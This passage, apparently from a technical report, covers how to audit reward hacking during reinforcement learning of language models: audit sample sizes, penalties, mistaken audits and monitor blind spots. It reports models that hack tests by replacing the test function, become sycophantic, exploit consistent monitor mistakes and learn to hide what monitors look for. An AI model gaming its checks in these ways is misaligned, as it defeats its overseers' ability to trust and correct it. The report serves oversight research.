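| A compromise designed to withstand shifts | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Sampling by past errors did worse than uniform sampling, probably because it rarely selected the records with new errors. When it did select one, the result received a large weight, which added noise. It would have needed about 32% more audits to match uniform sampling's precision. All three methods were still much better than the cheap estimate, which was off by 0.1145.

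Gupta constructed this case to be difficult for sampling by past errors, so it doesn't show how often such shifts happen. But we have reason to expect them in reinforcement learning, because audits discourage the hacks they find while the rest are still rewarded. The compromise method did slightly better than uniform sampling, so developers can use past errors without relying on them completely.

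The IRS has since changed its research audits in a way that partly addresses this problem. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two samples that the IRS selected with the help of AI models. For 2021, the first contained 1,500 returns. The IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about types of underreporting that were new or not recently seen, then chose at random within each group, so every return had a chance of selection. For the second sample, it picked 2,500 of the remaining returns because auditing them was likely to change the tax by a large amount.

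IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate of underreporting less certain. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, and the new design includes fewer than 500. For a simple random sample, that reduction would more than double the standard error. It's also unclear how well the new selection works, because as of August 2025 the IRS hadn't finished documenting how it would validate the models or evaluate the redesign.

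A developer could divide an audit budget similarly, using most labels on low-pass groups and the rest on random weak passes. The low-pass LeetCode runs used about 1,350 labels each, so setting aside a tenth would provide about 135 random checks. If the developer found no hacks in these, they could be 95% confident that hacks made up less than about 2.2% of weak passes, averaged over the run. Li and colleagues didn't test such a split, so it isn't known whether low-pass auditing would suppress hacking as quickly with a tenth fewer labels.

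## How often to audit

To detect or measure hacking, developers need a fixed number of audits, however many outputs the run produces. To deter hacks or train them away, they need to audit a certain share of the outputs, so the number of audits grows with the run. A few hundred audits can be plenty to detect or measure hacking but far too few to deter it or train it away.

### Finding a fault

If a share $q$ of outputs has a fault, one random audit misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ audits all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. To find at least one example with probability $C$, auditors need

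$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

A 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs requires 299 audits. The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, so the same 299 audits cover 3% of a run with 10,000 outputs and 0.03% of a run with a million. The total matters only when it is small, and even then only slightly, as a batch of 1,000 outputs still requires about 258 audits.

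Rare faults take many audits to find this way, such as 2,995 for a fault in 0.1% of outputs. Developers who suspect where a fault occurs can find it with far fewer audits by sampling there. If a hack appears in 1% of all outputs but 10% of the outputs on hard prompts, 29 random audits of the hard-prompt outputs are enough.

The formula applies to a single sample from a single policy. Suppose hacks make up 1% of outputs at each of ten checkpoints, and auditors check 299 outputs at each. The chance that at least one of the ten samples contains no hacks is then about 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 525 audits per checkpoint. Ameur and colleagues tested an interval for continuous monitoring, but its guarantee assumes a frozen agent. A policy in training keeps changing, so each checkpoint still needs its own sample.

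### Estimating how common hacks are

Finding one hack doesn't reveal how many there are. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the standard formula for a random audit,

$$n = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\tau^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate and $\tau$ is the standard error that the developer will accept. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a margin of 5 percentage points requires $\tau$ to be 2.55 points. For a hack rate near 25%, this takes about 288 audits. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 1,150.

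A second opinion from an AI judge can reduce these numbers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a study needs if a judge also rates every output. Let $n^*$ be the number of reviews needed without the judge, $N$ the number of outputs the judge rates, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's ratings predict. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

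$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-R^2}}.$$

With $R^2=0.7$ and 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human reviews are as informative as $n^*=200$ would be without the judge. Judging more outputs can't reduce the number of human reviews needed below $n^*(1-R^2)=60$.

For audits of weak passes, this judge must differ from the grader that supplies the training reward, because that grader accepted every weak pass and so its verdicts can't separate the hacks from the correct answers. A judge becomes less useful as hacks become rarer. If it flags 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, its $R^2$ is 0.70 when a quarter of weak passes are hacks. When only 1% are hacks, most of its flags are false alarms, and its $R^2$ drops to 0.13.

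Using a judge can also increase the number of human labels developers need. Choi and colleagues considered a method in which developers measure a judge's error rates on a human-labeled set of correct and incorrect answers, then use those rates to correct its pass rate on everything else. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Even under favorable assumptions, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit. On a benchmark with images, none did.

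Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it this way would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well. Kim's method is safer because the human verdicts also count as direct measurements, so a useless judge wastes money but doesn't increase the number of human reviews.

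### Dividing a sample between groups

Auditors can sort outputs into groups, called *strata*, and draw a random sample from each. They weight each group's result by the group's share of all outputs. This keeps the estimate unbiased however they divide the labels among the strata, although the division affects its precision.

Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, sorted by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the typical errors in its estimated accuracy were:

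| Division of the labels | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal number for each group | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation, using the true variances | 2.41 points |

A plain random sample of 200 answers would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Giving each group the same number of labels was less accurate than ignoring the groups, because many labels went to tiny groups while most answers fell into a few large ones.

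*Neyman allocation* minimizes the error by giving group $j$ a number of labels

$$n_j \propto \pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the group's share of all outputs and $\theta_j$ is its hack rate (or its accuracy, in a study of accuracy). Large groups get more labels, and so do groups where verdicts are hard to predict. On MMLU-Pro it hardly improved on proportional allocation, but it can help more when a small group contains most of the hacks. Suppose that 90% of weak passes come from a group with a 2% hack rate and the other 10% come from one with a 50% hack rate. Neyman allocation spends 57 of 200 labels on the small group, and the typical error is 1.24 points, compared with 1.46 for proportional allocation and 1.78 for a plain random sample. Matching the precision of that plain sample would take about half as many labels.

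The formula depends on the hack rates that auditors are trying to estimate. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten labels per group, which the developer uses to estimate each group's variance. If all ten answers are correct, they count the group's accuracy as 95.5% instead of 100%, because an estimated variance of zero would imply that the group needed no more labels. The final estimate has to treat the pilot separately from the later labels. Pooling them can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results determined how many labels came afterwards.

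A pilot to decide how to allocate audits may not be worth running. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform audits came within 8% of the best possible variance. An allocation based on a pilot did hardly any better with 20,000 agent runs, though it came within 2% with 500,000. Kim found similarly small gains when a judge's ratings already contribute to the estimate. Auditing more where the judge was less reliable saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, and barely 2% when its reliability differed moderately between groups. Proportional allocation is a sensible default unless developers already know where hacks are concentrated.

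### Changing what the policy learns

None of these sample sizes is large enough to change behavior in a long run. Deterrence requires auditing a fraction $p \ge (a-b)/(a-c)$ of weak passes, which is half under the reflected penalty. A run with 50,000 weak passes would need at least 25,000 audits.

Targeted audits can correct training with fewer. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the audited push has to outweigh the push on the hacks left alone, which means that

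$$\sum_g y_g\, d_{k_g} > J_0,$$

where $J_0$ is the hack mass without audits, $y_g$ is the average number of labels spent on group $g$, and $d_{k_g}$ is the value of a label in a group with that many weak passes. In the earlier batch of four groups with 24 hacks, $J_0$ was 1.63. Low-pass auditing reaches that total with about 7 labels, or 29% of the weak passes. Auditing whole groups at random takes 12 labels on average, or 50%.

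Those groups contained only hacks and failures. When a group also contains correct answers, an audit more than reverses the push toward hacking, because the caught hacks then rank below the correct answers too. In a LeetCode group with six hacks, six correct answers and four failures, a full audit with the reflected penalty changes each hack's normalized advantage from +0.56 to −1.12. Auditing such groups a third of the time is enough to cancel the push. The necessary audit rate therefore depends on the mix of groups in the batch as well as the penalty.

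### Where the threshold was in LeetCode

Li and colleagues tried several budgets for low-pass auditing, starting from a policy that hacked 24.2% of the time:

| Share of weak passes audited | Treatment of caught hacks | Hacks, last ten of 40 steps | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reflected penalty, −2.5 | 40.2% and 45.0% | 801 in the first run |
| 10% | Heavier penalty, −11.5 | 7.9% and rising | – |
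| 10% | −2.5, with the change in advantages multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% | 456 |
| 20% | −2.5 | 0.12% and 0.27% | about 800–870 |
| 33% | −2.5 | 0–0.16% | 1,314–1,385 |

With the ordinary reflected penalty, the threshold audit rate was between 10% and 20%. Auditing at 10% instead of 20% saved almost no labels, because hacking in the failed 10% run kept the number of weak passes high.

The multiplier of 3.1 came from a calculation on about 1,000 prompts, in which auditing everything would have lowered the hack mass 3.1 times as much as auditing 10% did. A tenth of the labels, used on low-pass groups, therefore achieved about a third of the full effect, and the multiplier made up the rest. Sakib and colleagues' correction, which audits groups at random and amplifies the change in their advantages, also worked at 10%, leaving 0.82% hacks. The heavier penalty suppressed hacking for only about 15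 steps, because normalization limits the effect of a larger penalty.

The 20% figure comes from two runs of a four-billion-parameter model in one environment, which is too little evidence for a general rule. In Countdown-Code, with a three-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues tested low-pass audits at only one rate, 28%. It worked, so the threshold there could be much lower. Moya and colleagues found that auditing a quarter was enough on their digit task, but they used a different correction. Li and colleagues' runs lasted 40 steps and began after hacking was well established, and they didn't test whether hacking would return later. Larger models may also find more kinds of hack, and would produce a different mix of groups.

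The calculation is more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentage. Developers can estimate the hack mass for their own policy and raise the audit rate until the estimate is clearly negative. This test predicted most of the outcomes in these two environments, but it requires a true verdict on every weak pass in the sample. One sample of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 weak passes, more than the 5,089 labels it took to audit every weak pass in a whole 40-step run. The calculation is therefore worthwhile only if the run is much longer than that, or if a smaller sample gives a clear enough estimate.

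Results from semi-supervised training don't settle how often to audit either. *TraPO* (2025) reports coming close to fully supervised training with 10% of the labels, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports beating fully supervised models with the same share. In that work, a label is the correct answer to a question, so one label can grade every output in a group. For unlabelled questions, rewards depend on how far the model's answers agree with each other. An audit label covers a single output and is meant to counter a hack that training is already reinforcing.

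### Budgets that adjust themselves

Li and colleagues set the audit budget as a share of weak passes, so they use fewer labels as hacks disappear. In the last ten steps of one LeetCode run, low-pass auditing used about 35 labels per step. Random group auditing at the same rate used about 67, because hacking had spread and 80% of outputs were weak passes.

This adjustment is crude because correct answers are also weak passes. If the policy improved until it solved 90% of the problems without hacking, a 33% budget would rise to 76 labels per step, even though there would be no hacks to catch. Developers could instead tie the budget to the hack rate in recent random audits, and lower it while those audits find no hacks.

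They would still need a floor of random audits, or they wouldn't notice if hacking returned. Low-pass audits can't do this job alone, since they may never reach a group with many passes. To choose the floor, suppose that the share of weak passes that are hacks grows by a fraction $g$ at each step, and that auditors check $m$ random weak passes per step. By the time the share reaches $q$, they have caught about $mq/g$ hacks on average. The chance of having caught none falls to 5% when that average is 3, so auditors will probably notice the problem by the time

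$$q \approx \frac{3g}{m}.$$

If hacking doubles every ten steps, $g$ is about 7.2%. Five random audits per step will then probably catch a hack before hacks exceed 4.3% of weak passes. With twenty audits per step, that figure is 1.1%, and with one it is about 22%. The starting share of hacks hardly matters, as long as it was small.

A minimum audit probability also keeps inverse-propensity weights from becoming enormous, and Ameur and colleagues build one into their version of Neyman allocation.

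### Rates that labeling companies recommend

Appen, which sells data labeling, recommends in its guide *RLVR* that experts audit 100–200 passing outputs at each checkpoint. If a hack makes up 1% of passing outputs, 100 random audits have a 63% chance of finding an example, and 200 have an 87% chance. If the hack rate is near 25%, 100 audits would estimate it to within about 8 percentage points, and 200 to within about 6. These audits are a reasonable routine check for common hacks, but there are far too few of them to correct training in a run with tens of thousands of weak passes.

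Companies tend to let the customer set the rate of gold items. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes test questions that appear at an interval the customer chooses. Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, calculates the budget for quality control from the ratio of control tasks to ordinary ones. A percentage would be a poor guide, because the precision of a rater's score depends on how many gold items that rater has answered. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater who labels 1,000 items answers 50 gold items, while a rater who labels 40 answers two.

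### A budget for 100,000 outputs

Suppose a developer plans a run of 400 steps with 250 outputs each. An AI grader costs $0.01 per output, and an expert audit costs $5. At the start, 35% of outputs are correct and 25% are hacks. The developer expects low-pass auditing of 20% of weak passes to remove the hacks within 40 steps, as it did in LeetCode, and expects 45% of outputs to be correct after that.

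The first 40 steps produce 6,000 weak passes and the other 360 produce 40,500. The developer also pays for five random audits of weak passes at every step:

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades for all outputs | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| Low-pass audits, first 40 steps | 1,200 | $6,000 |
| Low-pass audits, remaining steps | 8,100 | $40,500 |
| Random audits, whole run | 2,000 | $10,000 |
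| Total | | $57,500 |

Auditing every weak pass would cost $232,500. In this plan, about four fifths of the money goes to correction and about a sixth to measurement. The random audits total 300 every 60 steps, which gives a 95% chance of catching at least one hack if hacks make up 1% of weak passes.

Most of the money goes on low-pass audits after the hacks have almost disappeared. Cutting these audits from 20% to 5% after step 40 would save $30,375, more than half the total. Li and colleagues didn't test such a cut. Their 10% budget failed when a quarter of outputs were hacks, which doesn't show that 5% would fail when there are almost none. The random audits make the cut less risky to try. If hacking returned and doubled every ten steps, they would probably detect it by the time hacks made up about 4% of weak passes, and the developer could go back to 20%.

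The best split depends heavily on the price of an audit. At $50 each, the low-pass audits in the original plan would cost $465,000, while a single sample of 299 outputs would cost about $15,000. The developer would probably do better to buy a few such samples and spend the rest on repairing the loopholes they reveal. If audits cost ten cents each, the developer could audit every weak pass for $4,650 and wouldn't need to choose an audit rate.

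## When the audit is wrong

Every scheme so far treats the audit as correct, but audits can be wrong too. A tired expert may reject a correct answer or accept a hack. A test suite may accept the same faulty program every time because nobody wrote a test for that fault. Two careful experts may disagree about an answer because the question allows more than one.

### What a false accusation costs

Let $f$ be the chance that an auditor who checks a correct answer wrongly calls it a hack. A correct answer then loses $a-c$ with probability $pf$, so its average reward is

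$$a - pf\,(a-c).$$

In Countdown-Code, with an audit rate of 28% and $f=5\%$, auditors wrongly flag 1.4% of correct answers. The cost depends on the penalty:

| Reward for a caught hack | Average loss per correct answer | Advantage of a lone correct answer, if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ($c=b$) | 0.014 | 0 |
| −0.8 (reflected) | 0.028 | −0.875 |
| −5.94 (IPW) | 0.100 | −5.37 |

A correct answer normally earns 1.0 more than a failure, so the IPW penalty reduces that lead by a tenth. The last column uses centered advantages for a group with one correct answer and seven failures. The correct answer has an advantage of +0.875 when it isn't flagged, so one mistaken flag with the IPW penalty outweighs the reinforcement from six such answers.

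Under IPW, auditing less often doesn't reduce the average loss, because the penalty grows as the audit rate falls. The average loss is always $f$ times the gap between $a$ and the target reward, here 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10. At an audit rate of 1%, one correct answer in 2,000 loses 200 points, which still averages to 0.10 per correct answer.

Auditors also miss hacks. Let $d$ be the share of checked hacks that they recognize. Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, as in the economic model of wrongful punishment. With $d=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, a correct answer's average lead over a hack is 15% smaller than with perfect auditors. A heavier penalty can restore the lead, but it also punishes wrongly flagged correct answers more.

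Standard-deviation normalization limits the harm from one mistake, but it can make a mild penalty as harmful as a severe one. In a group of 16 with one correct answer and 15 failures, falsely accusing the correct answer changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, whether the penalty $c$ is −0.25 or −296.5.

### Who gets accused

As with an AI judge's flags, most audit flags are false when hacks are rare. With the same $d$ and $f$, about 5% of flagged outputs are correct answers if half of the weak passes are hacks, but about 85% are correct if only 1% are hacks. An audit scheme that succeeds in making hacks rare can therefore end up penalizing mostly correct answers.

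Low-pass auditing also puts rare successes at greater risk, because it checks every weak pass in the groups it selects. A lone correct answer to a hard problem has the full 5% chance of a false accusation, compared with less than 2% under random audits of a third of weak passes. GRPO reinforces these rare successes most. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because both of their environments had a reliable automatic check as ground truth.

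One remedy is to have a second expert confirm each flag before penalizing the output. If the two experts' mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a correct answer falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of flagging a hack falls only from 90% to 81%. When 1% of weak passes are hacks, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 85% to 23%, and only about 6% of the audited outputs need a second look. A majority vote of three experts would catch 97% of hacks and wrongly flag 0.7% of correct answers, but every audit would need at least two experts.

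Developers could instead reduce the penalty when a flag is likely to be wrong. If only 15% of flags are right, they could apply 15% of the penalty. In Countdown-Code, with the reflected penalty, this would also cut a hack's average loss from 0.50 to 0.08. Hacking could then return, whereas a second opinion preserves most of the deterrent.

### Penalizing flagged outputs or dropping them

Developers can avoid penalizing correct answers by dropping flagged outputs from training, as IQuest-Q1's developers did with confirmed hacks. Wong and colleagues compared penalizing flagged outputs with dropping them in their LeetCode environment, using true labels, real monitors, and simulated monitors that made random mistakes.

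The team's first comparison, in 2025, used three runs per setting. With true labels, hacking ended near 0% when flagged outputs were penalized and at 0.9% when they were dropped. Across all the monitors, including inaccurate ones, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs that dropped flagged outputs and in one that penalized them. Coding performance was worse with less accurate monitors under both methods, but at equal accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

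With a 90% accurate monitor, the model still learned to hack in one of the three runs with a penalty. The penalty equaled the 3 points for passing the tests, so a hack averaged 0.8 points, while an honest attempt that failed the tests earned at most 0.5. A 4-point penalty would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1. But it would have raised the average deduction for false accusations from 0.3 to 0.4 points per honest output.

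More generally, suppose the monitor is wrong about a share $e$ of both hacks and honest outputs, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$. With a penalty equal to the reward for passing, honesty earns more than hacking only if

$$e < \frac{s}{2}.$$

The monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate on problems that the model solves 35% of the time, and more than 90% accurate on problems that it solves 20% of the time.

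The later experiments used ten runs per setting and trained for longer. Dropping failed in four of the ten runs even though it removed every hack. As in the $c=b$ runs of Li and colleagues, training kept rewarding correct programs that also replaced the test function. A penalty trains the policy to stop replacing the test function, whereas dropping only withholds the reward for the hack.

One setup used a very heavy penalty, proportional to the score from a classifier that read the model's internal activations and as large as twice the reward for passing. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving almost only incorrect responses. In one example of this kind of collapse, nearly all the flagged outputs were false alarms. Some outputs that made no attempt at the problem avoided the penalty and so scored better than honest failures.

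Dropping flagged responses can work even when the monitor is very inaccurate. In a medical chat environment, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. On a test set, a classifier flagged 75% of these sycophantic responses but also 48% of the others. Wong and colleagues dropped the flagged responses and also used easier training questions. Together, these changes cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Dropping is therefore a reasonable choice when false positives are common, as long as developers check that the underlying behavior isn't spreading.

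### Blind spots

The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. As with errors in cheap feedback, the policy can exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for.

An audit that can't recognize some hacks also causes training to reinforce them more strongly, because catching other hacks lowers the average reward they are compared with. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has six failures and two hacks, and the audit can recognize only one of the hacks. Without an audit, each hack has a centered advantage of +0.75. If auditors catch the recognizable hack and give it a reward of −0.8, the other's advantage rises to +1.0. With the IPW penalty of −5.94, it rises to +1.64.

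Tests can accept incorrect fixes. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined fixes written by three AI tools for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed in their own fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed.

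The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would make an accepted fix behave differently from the developers' fix. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these and found 22 that were certainly wrong, 11 of which had passed every developer test. They estimated that 11.0% of all accepted fixes were wrong, so the full developer test suite missed about three in ten of the wrong ones.

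*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with newer models and five benchmarks. Its auditing agent reads the task and the submitted program, then writes tests for requirements the program may violate. The agent keeps a test only if the reference solution passes. Of 4,487 programs that had passed their benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. Counting those as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

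In one case, the benchmark checked that a compressed file was smaller than another but never tried to open it. The submitted program cut off the end of the file if it was too large, which left the file unreadable.

Some of the 1,545 may be false positives. A second agent rejects any test that checks for more than the task requires, but it is also a language model and can misread the task. The reference solution shows that a program can pass the test, but it doesn't show that the task requires what the test checks.

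Consistent false rejections tend to be less harmful than consistent false acceptances. In one arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the check rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all the correct answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. The other consistent false rejections they tried also mostly delayed learning. Such errors can still teach the policy an odd style, and if the check rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy learns nothing from those questions.

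Consistent false acceptances did lasting damage, and the check's initial error rate didn't predict how much. When Egashira and colleagues used a check that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, accuracy leveled off below what a perfect check achieved. Accepting near misses on only one side lowered the initial error rate but made final accuracy even worse, probably because it trained the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

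Adding auditors helps only if they miss different errors. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the AI judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. A human expert or a new set of tests might be more independent than another language model.

If developers have a better check that takes more resources to run, they can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed check with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect check on every tenth training step mostly restored learning where accuracy had leveled off, but only slowed the decline where accuracy had collapsed. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. The models usually kept the behavior that fooled the flawed check but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed check then accepted everything,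 so the models learned almost entirely from the steps with the perfect check.

Developers can also add each newly discovered fault to the audit. In a cheaper version of their method, Yao and colleagues audit randomly chosen programs in depth and run the new tests on all the other programs for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty programs at 15.4% of the cost. This version can miss a fault that occurs only in programs outside the sample, and the second agent doesn't review each further failure that a shared test produces.

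### When experts disagree

Some outputs have no clear ground truth. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 fixes and couldn't decide whether 51 of them were correct, because the task descriptions lacked enough detail. One task was to stop a program from crashing when it saved a chart. The AI tool's fix stopped the crash, but the reloaded chart had lost its link to the drawing area. The developers' fix preserved that link, but it was unclear from the description whether a correct fix had to.

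The 11.0% estimate counts none of these unclear fixes as wrong. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. That range is much wider than the sampling error of about 3 points either way, so inspecting more fixes under the same vague descriptions wouldn't settle the question.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. Wong and colleagues had people check the AI judges behind their reward labels without seeing the judges' verdicts. People and the judge agreed in 96% of 50 cases on whether a medical answer was consistent with a physician's, and 88.5% of the time on whether a reference text supported claims in a biography. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the medical answers and 0.73 for the biographies.

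These figures measure agreement between people and a language model, and two experts might agree more or less often. But if any two graders each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Agreement of 88.5% then implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time. If they share some mistakes, the true error rate is higher, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

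When experts still disagree after discussing an output, a full penalty would train the policy to satisfy whichever expert happened to audit it. Developers could drop the output or scale the penalty by the share of experts who reject it. If one of three experts rejects a Countdown-Code output, the reflected penalty would lower its reward from 1.2 to 0.53 rather than to −0.8. If the question is vague, rewriting it fixes the problem for later outputs too. Yao and colleagues classify some failures as faults in the task description and don't count them against the program.

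### Correcting the estimated hack rate

Mistaken audits also distort estimates of how common hacks are. If the true share of hacks among weak passes is $h$, auditors flag a share

$$o = d\,h + f\,(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{o-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose that auditors check 300 random weak passes and flag 42, or 14%. The corrected hack rate depends on their error rates:

| Hacks recognized ($d$) | Correct answers wrongly flagged ($f$) | Corrected hack rate |
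|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 13.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 20.0% |

The last row resembles a test suite that never rejects a correct program but misses 30% of hacks. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by $d-f$.

As with an AI judge's error rates, developers need to measure $d$ and $f$ on current outputs. They can do this by having a more careful panel re-audit some of them. Suppose the panel reviews all 42 flagged outputs and a random 60 of the 258 that the auditors accepted. If it confirms 30 of the flags and finds one missed hack among the 60, the estimated hack rate is

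$$\frac{30 + 258\times\frac{1}{60}}{300}\approx 11.4\%.$$

This takes 102 panel reviews and assumes nothing about the original auditors, although it treats the panel as correct. Most of the remaining uncertainty about these 300 outputs comes from the accepted ones. One missed hack in 60 is compatible with a rate of up to about 9% among accepted outputs, which would put the overall hack rate near 18%. To narrow that range, the panel would have to review more of the accepted outputs, even though nearly all of them are probably correct.
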